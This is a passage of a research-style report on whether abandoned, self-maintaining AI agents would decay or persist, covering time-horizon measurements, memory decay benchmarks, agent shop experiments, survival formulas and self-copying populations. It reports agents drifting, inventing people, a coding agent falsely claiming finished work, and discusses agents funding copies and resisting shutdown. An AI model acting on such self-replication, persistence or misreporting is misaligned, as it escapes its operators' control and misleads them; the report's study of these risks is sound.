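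GLM-5.2 did not copy itself in the last test because it takes up 372 GB even at 4 bits, far more than the emulated devices could hold. Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real television boxes costing about $55 each, which together generated 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes 21 minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on their tests by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at the past rate. That forecast extends a trend on simplified tests, and they acknowledge that no full replicator exists yet.

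An ordinary fallback faces the same mismatch between ability and size. A model that can reliably handle a whole repair needs hardware that a small agent cannot pay for, and a model that fits on the agent's own server may fail partway through. The agent can get around some of this by preparing while its strong hosted model still works. It can download a small model, install and pin the inference server, write checks for the small model's output, and try it on a day's work. If the hosted model then disappears, the small model only has to do routine work, though a later break that needs a real repair could still stop the agent. None of these evaluations tested an agent that prepared such a fallback and then had to rely on it.

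## What happens to agents left running for weeks or months?

An agent can get worse even if no service changes, no model is retired and nobody edits its code. Suppose the example agent writes notes at the end of each morning's cycle and reads them at the start of the next. After three months it has condensed those notes many times. It may have lost a contact's new address, kept an old instruction beside the one that replaced it, or turned a wrong guess from the second week ("the feed is always empty on Mondays") into a rule. Tests of its code would not catch these faults, because they are in the notes.

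An agent has stopped if its process has crashed or its balance is empty, and it has drifted if it still starts every cycle on time but no longer does its job. Both count as the end in the decay argument, but a drifted agent keeps spending money and can look healthy from outside.

### METR's time horizon

The usual measure of how long an agent can work is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on software tasks, had agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the agents' success rates. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts that agents succeed half the time. It doesn't depend on how long the agent takes.

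The fitted curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 1. The gap is wide because success declines gradually with length, so a model that can sometimes do a day's work still fails a fair number of one-hour tasks.

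The 80% figure is less informative than it looks. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so the data on short tasks do not determine the 80% figure separately, according to a METR note of January 2026. If a model improves only on the hardest tasks, the curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall. Kwa and colleagues also had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, which matter most for an agent that nobody is checking.

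The highest 50% time horizon measured on the older set of tasks is Claude Mythos Preview's, which METR put at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026. Its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves to locate the 50% point, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) acknowledged that the newest models failed few of the tasks. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

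On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks, for which METR estimated human completion times, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An unattended agent needs judgement of this kind to decide whether its own work is still worth doing.

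Time horizons measured on benchmarks also seem to overstate what agents do in ordinary work. Naam, a commentator who thinks forecasters rely too heavily on METR's chart, used data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, while an engineer's request may be vague. The example agent's routine work falls somewhere between the two.

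### Does an agent fail at a steady rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early data. If a task consists of many steps, and each step has some chance of ending the attempt, then the agent fails at a constant rate per hour of human-equivalent work. Survival analysts call that rate the hazard. Success then falls exponentially:

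$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ becomes a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would finish half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks.

The next table compares this model with a METR-style curve, using a $\beta$ of 0.8 and a horizon of 16 hours for both.

| Length of the task for a person | Constant hazard | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98.9% | 96.5% |
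| 4 hours | 84% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 0.1% | 14% |

The two models' predictions differ most for long tasks. The constant-hazard model gives an agent almost no chance of finishing a month's work in one go, while the other gives it about one chance in seven. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the data.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Early in 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted a curve that lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on, and found that the rate fell for both people and agents. Ord revised his view accordingly in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If he is right, an agent that survives the first hours of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later hour, which would be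 encouraging for long runs.

An agent's hazard, or rate of failure per hour, can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half suit it badly, with a half-life of 2 hours. The agent fails 27% of two-hour tasks. Going from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks adds eight hours but lowers the success rate by only 21% of its 8-hour value, because almost all the successes on tasks that long come from the kind that suits the agent.

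Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem affects METR's data generally. Any METR-type curve with a $\beta$ of 1 or less could come from either a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or a rising hazard, and measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish the two.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, doing a four-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing one eight-hour task, so the chance that both attempts succeed should equal the chance of success on a single task twice as long. If the hazard rises within a task, one eight-hour task is riskier than two four-hour ones, and the rate of double success will match that of a task less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, it will match that of a task more than twice as long.

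Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's first release, the data suggested a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models. In the second release, the data suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao included all tasks, but for none of them when Zhao included only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

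The result also depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are instead harder throughout, an agent's hazard would seem to rise even if it made no more errors as it went along. To find out, researchers would have to stop the same task at several lengths and compare the results. Nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less reliable as they work, and the evidence for a decline is weaker than it seemed in early 2026.

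### Catching and undoing errors

Agents correct some of their own errors, which is one reason to expect the hazard to fall, or at least to be low. Suppose errors occur at a rate $\lambda$ and the agent catches and undoes a share $c$ of them before they do harm. It then fails at the rate $\lambda(1-c)$, so an agent that catches 90% of its errors has a half-life ten times as long as one that catches none. The hazard is lower but still constant, as long as $c$ doesn't change during the run.

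In transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to mistakes where GPT-4 had often repeated the same unsuccessful action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. The results on tool faults and long coding projects fit this pattern. Agents noticed most errors that produced a message but seldom noticed their own earlier mistakes in code. For such mistakes $c$ is close to zero, and an agent that builds on them may find later ones harder to spot.

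### One long task or many short ones

An agent that runs for a month is seldom doing a single month-long task. If a person would need 15 minutes to write the example agent's daily summary, the agent does thirty 15-minute tasks in a month. If the days are independent, then by the figures in the table it would get all thirty right 72% of the time with a constant hazard and 35% of the time with the METR-type curve.

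An agent's repeated attempts at the same task probably aren't independent. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found METR's agents either solved a task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the attempts had been independent. In another preprint Zhao discusses, the task length at which agents had a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four was only about 2.3 times shorter than the length at which they had a 50% chance of succeeding once. With a constant failure rate over time, it would be four times shorter. An agent that can do its daily job will therefore tend to keep doing it, while one that can't will fail most days, which an operator would probably notice in the first week.

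The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models, while longer ones get steadily harder. An agent with a horizon of several hours could therefore find a 15-minute summary harder or easier than the smooth curve predicts, depending on what makes that summary hard.

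Most failures in a daily cycle do no lasting damage. If the agent writes a poor summary on Tuesday, it starts again on Wednesday. A failure persists only if it leaves something behind, such as a wrong note, a bad edit to the harness, an order placed twice or an emptied account. So whether an agent lasts for months depends largely on the memory it carries from one day to the next.

### How memory decays

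AgingBench, a benchmark that Zhu, Ro and colleagues released in May 2026 and later ran on newer models, measures this decay directly. It generates histories of conversations between a user and an agent, in settings such as a personal assistant, a research notebook and a software project. Facts from one session matter many sessions later. Some of them change, and others resemble each other. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the agent answers questions about these facts, and ordinary code checks the answers. The team tested ten memory systems and ran 18 histories for each combination of system and model.

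They separate four kinds of decay. In compression, the agent drops a detail while summarising. In interference, the detail is still stored, but similar entries crowd it out. In revision, the agent answers with an outdated value. In maintenance, an event such as a change of model removes something the agent had kept. The table gives the losses from the first three kinds by session 50 for two recent small models, GPT-6 Luna and then Claude Haiku 5.5.

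| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history, searched by similarity | 0% / 0% | 37% / 29% | 54% / 56% |
| Running summary | 56% / 60% | 21% / 24% | 13% / 35% |
| Repeatedly consolidated notes | 97% / 88% | 17% / 23% | 4% / 13% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% / 1% | 3% / 3% | 6% / 4% |
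| SimpleMem, which extracts facts and searches them | 0% / 0% | 11% / 4% | 9% / 6% |

An agent that keeps its full history often retrieves the wrong entry. If one of the example agent's contacts has changed address twice, a search of the raw history finds all three addresses, and the agent uses an old one about half the time. Consolidated notes handle the change well because each rewrite keeps the latest value, but they lose nearly all the unchanged facts that no recent conversation mentioned.

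The last two rows are much better than the others. Zhu, Ro and colleagues rightly stress that no system was best at everything, but Haiku 5.5 with self-managed notes lost almost nothing in any column. Older models did far worse with the same method. GPT-4o mini lost 76% of the facts and gave an old value for half of the facts that had changed. Memory decay may therefore be a smaller problem for an agent with a good current model and a sensible memory system than the paper's title (*Your Agents Are Aging Too*) suggests.

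The histories are short, however, with fifty sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens. The example agent, making 33 requests a day of the size priced earlier, would process that many tokens in about a day and a half, though much of its traffic repeats the same text. Zhu, Ro and colleagues found that memory held to a tight word limit decayed under every model they tested, and an agent that runs for years has to limit its memory somehow.

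A better model improved only the stages that the model itself carried out. With the raw history, GPT-6 Luna lost as much accuracy to interference as GPT-4o mini (37%), because the search decided what the model saw. To find which stage caused the errors, Zhu, Ro and colleagues replaced one stage at a time with a perfect version. For example, if an agent answers 50% of questions correctly, 80% when the search always finds the right entries, and 95% when it reads the relevant parts of the original conversations, then 30 points of its error come from searching, 15 from what it failed to write down and 5 from reasoning. An unattended agent can run this test on its old notes only if it has kept the original conversations.

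Changing the model can erase memory too. Zhu, Ro and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the old one. Systems that search a store lost almost nothing. But where Claude Haiku 4.5 had kept consolidated notes, switching to Haiku 5.5 erased a further 64% of the stored facts, probably because Haiku 5.5 condenses more heavily. When each model kept such notes from the start, Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts and Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. An agent that moves to a newer model should therefore copy its notes first, because the new model may shorten them soon after the switch.

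Drift of this kind is hard to see in the agent's replies. As similar entries built up, the agents seldom said they didn't know and more often gave somebody else's value. They also did worse when a request needed a remembered fact without asking for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than when a question asked for the fact directly. Most of the failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of the agents' wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail. An unattended agent would send such a draft without a user reading it first.

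### A simulated shop and a real one

The clearest accounts of drift come from agents that ran small businesses, where sales and cash show whether the work is still getting done. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, 2025) put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

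The bad runs tended to begin with a small misunderstanding. An agent would assume that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, fail to restock, and treat the failure as a crisis. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. The models rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up, so better notes alone might not have prevented them.

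Later models did much better. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a second version of the benchmark, which simulates a full year. Nobody intervened in either version, but each run took far less time than the period it simulated. The suppliers and customers were programs, and their interfaces never changed.

Anthropic and Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the company's chat system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes below cost after an employee asked for one as a joke, gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for them, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

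At the end of March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When staff pointed out that it was a language model, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. On 1 April it wrongly concluded that the episode had been an April Fool's joke and went back to work. Anthropic could not say why the episode started or ended. This is a rare documented case of an agent that drifted badly and recovered without a repair, although people had been arguing with it throughout.

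People were closely involved in running Claudius's shop. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as its wholesaler, and customers wrote to it every day. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, people also moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools for tracking costs and customers, and added a second agent as its manager. The shop stopped losing money in most weeks. The manager supervised poorly, approving most of the lenient treatment that Claudius proposed, and some nights the two agents exchanged long messages about eternity instead of running the shop.

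### Agents with open-ended goals

The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run for the most calendar time of these cases. It began in April 2025 with four agents, each with its own computer, sharing a group chat in public view. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000 in a little over a month. They worked only a few hours each weekday, and Sage gave them a new goal every few weeks.

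GPT-4o, one of the first four agents, kept pausing itself for no apparent reason, and Sage eventually replaced it with GPT-4.1. Another agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, mistook its own misplaced clicks for faults in the computer. It concluded that it was trapped and published a plea for help, and Sage's staff encouraged it. In December 2025, agents that had been told to perform acts of kindness sent unrequested thank-you emails to well-known programmers, one of whom complained angrily in public. Sage then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. In each case the agent's software was working, and people intervened to correct the problem.

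The agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran for about two weeks while some twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. In one case, researchers got two agents to relay messages to each other, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost at most $1.50 at Claude Opus 5's prices, too little to trigger an alarm on the account balance.

If a fault made the example agent repeat a failed request every ten seconds, it would make 8,640 requests and spend about $194 a day, compared with its normal $22.50 a month. This would use up a prepaid balance of $500 in less than three days. A daily request limit in the harness prevents this and takes a few lines of code.

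### Stopped, drifted or unwatched

| Case | How long it ran | Main trouble | Who stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Months of simulated time | Misread deliveries, then stopped selling | Nobody |
| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Sales at a loss; invented people and events | Staff restocked the shop and customers challenged the agent daily |
| Project Vend, second phase | Several months | Overly lenient decisions; pointless overnight messages | Staff changed models, tools and procedures |
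| AI Village | From April 2025, a few hours each weekday | Idle agents, false beliefs, unwanted email | Staff replaced models, set new goals and changed instructions |
| *Agents of Chaos* | About two weeks | A message loop of at least nine days | Owners and researchers were present throughout |

None of these agents ran for months of real time without supervision or repair. The only ones that got no help ran in a simulation. Almost no unattended runs of that length have been published, partly because whoever documents a run is usually watching it. Forgotten agents may have run for months, usefully or not, without anyone recording it. Published runs therefore don't show how long an unattended agent typically lasts.

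In these cases, long-running agents drifted more often than they stopped. The process usually kept running, and the problems were in what the agent believed or chose to do. This was partly because the operators paid the bills and kept the services working, which removed most of the ordinary reasons for stopping.

Drift is easiest to detect when the work produces a number that the agent doesn't write itself. For a shop, that number is the bank balance, which reflects an empty shelf within days. Code in the harness could monitor the number and, if it collapses, restart the agent with its original instructions and an older copy of its notes. The example agent's work produces no such number. The agent could check that it sent a summary, that the summary was new, and that the articles in it were recent, but all three checks could pass every morning even if nobody read the summaries.

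## How long could a self-maintaining agent last?

An unattended agent lasts until something breaks that it cannot repair. Its lifetime depends on how often things break and how often its repairs work. The formula below combines these two rates, with illustrative numbers because nobody has measured either one on an agent running alone.

### The survival formula

Let $k$ be the number of forced changes a year that break the agent, and $r$ its repair rate. Assume that each repair succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that one failed repair ends the run. The chance that the agent lasts $t$ years is then

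$$S(t) = r^{kt}$$

Suppose the example agent faces four such changes a year, one when its model is retired and three in its outside services. With a repair rate of 0.9, it has a $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ chance of lasting one year and a $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ chance of lasting two. With a repair rate of 0.5, its chance of lasting one year is about 6%.

| Repair rate | Lasts one year | Lasts two years | Lasts five years | Half of such agents have stopped after |
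|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | about one in a million | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 0.3% | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 12% | 20 months |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 82% | 17 years |

The best repair rates in the upgrade benchmarks ranged from 27% to 99%, so an agent could last anywhere from a few months to many years. It would need to repair 96.6% of changes to have a 50% chance of lasting five years, and 99.5% to have a 90% chance.

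Real changes don't arrive on a schedule. If they come at random, four a year on average, some lucky agents meet only one or two. Averaging over the possible numbers of changes gives

$$S(t) = e^{-k(1-r)t}$$

which is the constant-hazard model with a hazard of $k(1-r)$ per year. For a repair rate of 0.9, the one-year figure barely moves, from 66% to 67%. For 0.5 it rises from 6% to 14%.

An agent's repair rate when it runs alone is probably lower than its benchmark score, because it first has to notice the fault. Kraishan measured noticing rates of about 91% for errors and 59% for wrong values. At those rates, an agent that correctly repairs 90% of the faults it notices would repair about 82% of the changes that raise an error and 53% of the silent ones. If two of the year's four changes are silent, its chance of lasting the year falls from 66% to 19%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic,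 since the agent has more than one chance to notice a silent fault that recurs every morning.

Four changes a year is also a guess, and the true number depends on whose services the agent uses. If hosted MCP servers kept failing at the pace that Liu, Hu and colleagues measured, an agent that relied on five of them and replaced each one that failed would lose about seven a year. Repairing code doesn't help with a dead server, so the agent would have to find another that does the same job.

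### Several attempts at each repair

An agent whose first repair fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts give a repair rate of

$$r = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, allowing three attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 87.5%, and the chance of lasting a year from 6% to 59%. This takes only some extra model calls, but the agent must recognise when an attempt has succeeded, and its failures must not share a cause.

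An agent that can't tell a good repair from a bad one will keep its first attempt and gain nothing from the other two. Let $a$ be the share of wrong repairs that pass the agent's own test, and assume that the test passes every correct one. The agent makes another attempt only after a wrong repair that its test rejects, which happens with probability $x = (1-p)(1-a)$. Three attempts then give

$$r = p\,(1 + x + x^2)$$

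Chen, Zhu and colleagues' results put $a$ at 41% for tests on typical inputs and 6.5% when one extra input targets the changed behaviour. With $p = 0.5$, the first value gives a repair rate of 69% and a 23% chance of lasting a year, and the second gives 84% and 51%. Writing one good test therefore helps this agent more than a moderately better model would.

Some agents have accepted their own failed work without testing it. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent Codex would sometimes falsely claim to have finished extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist, according to Fortune (2026). Newer versions may do this less often. If the agent's own report decides when to stop, allowing three attempts can be no better than allowing one, because a false claim of success ends the retries. The harness should therefore run the test and check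 the result itself.

Failures that share a cause are harder to remove. If an agent can always repair half of all changes and never the other half, its repair rate stays at 50% however many times it tries. Real failures also overlap. Luo and colleagues ran ten configurations on DEPBENCH, and 68% of the 203 upgrades were solved by at least one configuration. If the configurations had failed independently, that figure would have been over 99%. Even with a perfect test to pick out the correct repair, a 68% repair rate gives an agent only a 21% chance of lasting a year.

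An agent can reduce its chance of failing the same way each time by changing something between attempts, such as the model it uses or the documentation it reads. If the fault has not cut off access to its model, it can also wait and try again later, when someone else may have published a fix.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every failed repair as fatal, but an agent that loses its news feed can often use web search instead. If only the yearly model change can end the run, an agent with a repair rate of 0.5 has a 50% chance of lasting a year instead of 6%, although on average it would finish the year with between one and two of its services broken.

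**Damage from poor repairs.** Assuming that repairs are independent is generous. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists faults that compound when an agent runs continually. For example, malicious or false entries in its long-term memory persist across sessions, and its behaviour can drift from what its developers intended as it reuses its own output. If the agent had a 90% chance of repairing the first change, 88% for the second and so on, its chance of lasting two years would be 22% instead of 43%. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that an agent that keeps all its old tests passing might avoid much of this decline.

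Moving to a better model can also raise the repair rate. Suppose the agent does this every year and each move halves the share of repairs that fail, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Its chance of lasting five years is then 45% instead of 12%, and its chance of survival never falls below about 44%, because the yearly risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. The decay argument therefore does not hold for an agent that improves this quickly. It is uncertain whether agents do, since model size helped little with tool faults in Zhu, Ma and colleagues' tests. The agent also has to be able to afford each new model.

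At $22.50 a month, a balance of $500 would last the example agent about 22 months. With a repair rate of 0.9, the agent has a 46% chance of still working when the money runs out, so breakage and lack of money are about equally likely to stop it. With a repair rate of 0.99, that chance is 93%, and better maintenance would hardly extend how long it runs.

An agent that is bad at repairs can outlast one that is good at them if fewer things can break it. An agent that pins every package, runs a local model and calls no outside services has a very small $k$. It isn't zero, because certificates expire and the hosting company may close. If one change breaks such an agent every four years and it can repair half of these breaks, it has a 42% chance of lasting five years. An agent that faces four breaking changes a year and repairs 90% of them has a 12% chance.

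Operators rarely want an agent without outside services, though. It has to run a weak model or use an expensive machine, and it cannot read the news or send email. Most useful work requires connections to such services, which raise $k$.

### Many copies

If enough agents are running, many can survive even when each one has a low chance of surviving. If 10,000 agents each independently have a 6% chance of lasting a year, about 600 will last, and the number will usually be between roughly 550 and 650.

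A larger starting population adds little time, and the repair rate matters much more. At a repair rate of 0.5, each change halves the population, so about one of the 10,000 is left after 13 changes, or a little over three years. At 0.9, the same decline takes 87 changes, or nearly 22 years.

The surviving agents are also better at repair, on average, than the original group. Suppose half of the 10,000 have a repair rate of 0.9 and half have 0.5. After a year, about 3,280 of the first half and 310 of the second are still running. Anyone who studied only the survivors would overestimate how well agents in general maintain themselves.

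These figures assume that the agents fail independently. But copies of one agent share a model and a harness, and often a provider, so they may fail together. In the extreme case, either every copy recovers from a given change or none does. At a repair rate of 0.5, the average number of survivors is still about 600, but there is a 6% chance that all 10,000 last the year and a 94% chance that none does. If the copies succeed or fail together only at the model retirement, and independently at the other three changes, there is a 50% chance that none is left and a 50% chance that about 1,250 are.

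Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent could fund copies of itself: a separate wallet for each copy, one wallet for all of them, or a private wallet for each copy that pays a share of its surplus to the developer. With one wallet, the developer can stop every copy by withdrawing the funds, and a single copy stuck in an expensive loop could accidentally stop the others by spending them. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them, so the most independent copies would probably be the least common.

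If copies go on making copies, a population can outlast all of its members. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow an equation from ecology to describe this:

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa q - \mu)$$

Here $N$ is the number of active agents and $\tau$ is the time one attempt to add agents takes. An attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and, if it succeeds, adds $\kappa$ agents on average. In the same time, a fraction $\mu$ of the existing agents is lost. Losses include agents that use up their budgets, lose their credentials or get shut down, and failed repairs would also count. The population grows if $q$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$.

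Suppose each agent tries to copy itself once every three months, each success adds one agent, and failed repairs are the only losses. If there is one breaking change every three months and the repair rate is 0.9, the population loses 10% of its agents in that time, so it grows if more than 10% of copying attempts succeed. With a repair rate of 0.5, more than half must succeed. A population that copies itself easily can therefore survive poor maintenance, but an agent on its own cannot.

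Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that agents working together to get computing resources for new copies can die out in a small group but multiply in a large one, if larger groups succeed more often. In their example, attempts must succeed 20% of the time for the population to hold steady, and a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time. If each doubling of the group raises the success rate modestly, the population would break even at about 463 agents.

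Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. The theory assumes that computing resources never become scarce and that the fraction lost stays constant. Both assumptions look doubtful for abandoned agents. The fraction lost could change because a single model retirement could remove most of a population in a day, and because large groups are easier to detect. Crawley and Tanaka note that both quantities could be made to depend on population size.

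### The case that decay ends most abandoned agents

The strongest evidence for the decay argument comes from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which deployed six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each was organised around keeping itself running instead of an assigned task. The agents used different models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a small local model. Every model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that used it up would stop.

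No agent earned enough to keep going before its $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had published, the first income any of them had earned on its own. The $5 was a third of one day's allowance but would cover about a week of the example agent's model calls.

The agents did not maintain themselves. The researchers created their accounts, repaired failures and made many of the changes the agents asked for. Early in the run, a harness setting woke one agent every five minutes. Dozens of overnight wake-ups, at a few cents each, used up most of its daily budget before the researchers lengthened the interval. An unattended agent with the same fault would have kept spending money on these wake-ups.

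Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that competently solves assigned problems is markedly weaker at finding and solving problems whose solution would help it persist. This matters for $r$ because coding benchmarks measure the rate for assigned repairs, while the decay argument depends on the rate for repairs that nobody assigns. If the rate for unassigned repairs is much lower, even a 99% benchmark score is weak evidence of how long an agent will last.

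OpenLife also shows obstacles that skill at repair does not remove. Signing up for a service often requires a phone number or a test meant to exclude machines, and some of the channels through which the agents tried to earn money were blocked. An agent can also keep its memory and learned skills but lose what the review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls authority persistence, the credentials or permission to act after the original interaction has ended. In the formula, a lost permission is a change with a repair rate near zero if the agent has nobody to ask.

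OpenLife is not a clean test of the decay argument, because the researchers kept changing the system while it ran, the prompt told the agents that they were artificial life, and stronger models now exist. The run can't show how long any of the six agents would have lasted alone.

Broader reviews reach similar judgements with less direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible, because agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. It found that only in certain laboratory settings had AI systems shown persistence, meaning continued operation despite attempts to shut them down. These findings are now several months old, and the report also noted that the length of task agents can handle had grown quickly. According to *From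 Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, from September, the public evidence is still much stronger for bounded episodes than for obligations that last weeks or months. This lack of evidence supports a limit on how long agents can last less strongly than observed failures would, and few researchers have tried to run an agent for that long without help.

An agent that has to pay its own bills would also have to compete for work with firms that use equal or better models, buy computing power more cheaply and employ people to fix what breaks. This competition would keep its income low. The argument doesn't apply to an agent whose bills somebody else is still paying, perhaps from a forgotten company account.

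### The case that self-maintenance removes the limit

Qu and colleagues make the fullest argument that agents could keep themselves running, and they describe four levels of independence. An agent at the first level depends on a sponsor. At the second, it pays its own costs but stops if its host shuts it down. At the third, it can restart itself elsewhere, so losing one machine doesn't stop it. At the fourth, it also repairs and adapts its own code, so nobody needs to maintain it.

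They accept that $k$ in the formula is large, because they expect platforms to change their policies and interfaces, and opportunities for profit to disappear. But they dispute that $r$ will stay too low, since an agent that followed their update procedure should recover from most changes. The falling price of running models should also make the agent's money last longer.

In reply to the economic objection, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent would need to make a profit only in one narrow line of work, or only during some periods. They mention an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in one week, and a model that its developer says costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running around the clock at that price would cost $168 a week, so on these figures an agent would just cover its costs. Both numbers are self-reported, and one good week is weak evidence of what an agent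 would earn over a year. Qu and colleagues also cite a test in which a leading agent succeeded at 2.5% of freelance projects.

They also concede that small errors can build up when an agent works from its own earlier output, and that scaling up models will not by itself remove the barriers to long-run reliability and stable self-modification. They claim that such agents are a near-term possibility, which could be true even if nearly all of today's agents fail.

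They also reject the idea that rare survivors wouldn't matter, pointing to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which began at the fringe and had lasting effects. This leaves less disagreement with the decay argument than there first appears to be. If 94% of 10,000 abandoned agents stop within a year, decay ends most of them, but about 600 remain. The survival rate is enough to judge whether a typical forgotten agent will stop, but judging whether any will persist also requires knowing how many agents there are and how alike their failures are.

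Hu and Fangting disagree with the decay argument about what counts as lasting. They accept that an agent without an owner changes. Nobody detects or corrects its drift, so the drift compounds, and its environment keeps selecting whatever behaviour covers its costs. Eventually the owner's objective no longer describes what the agent does. They still call such an agent alive, and compare it to a domesticated animal that has gone feral. Under the decay argument's definition, the agent lasted only until it stopped doing its job.

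The choice of definition changes the value of $r$. Suppose the example agent permanently loses its email service and starts selling short articles instead of sending summaries. It has failed to repair the change if its job was to send summaries, but it has survived if it only needs to be able to pay for its next model call. Survival in Hu and Fangting's sense is easier after a break because any paying activity counts, but it requires an income, which the six OpenLife agents could not earn. Hu and Fangting's closest real example is Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents. Some of its agents survived under market pressure and others went extinct.
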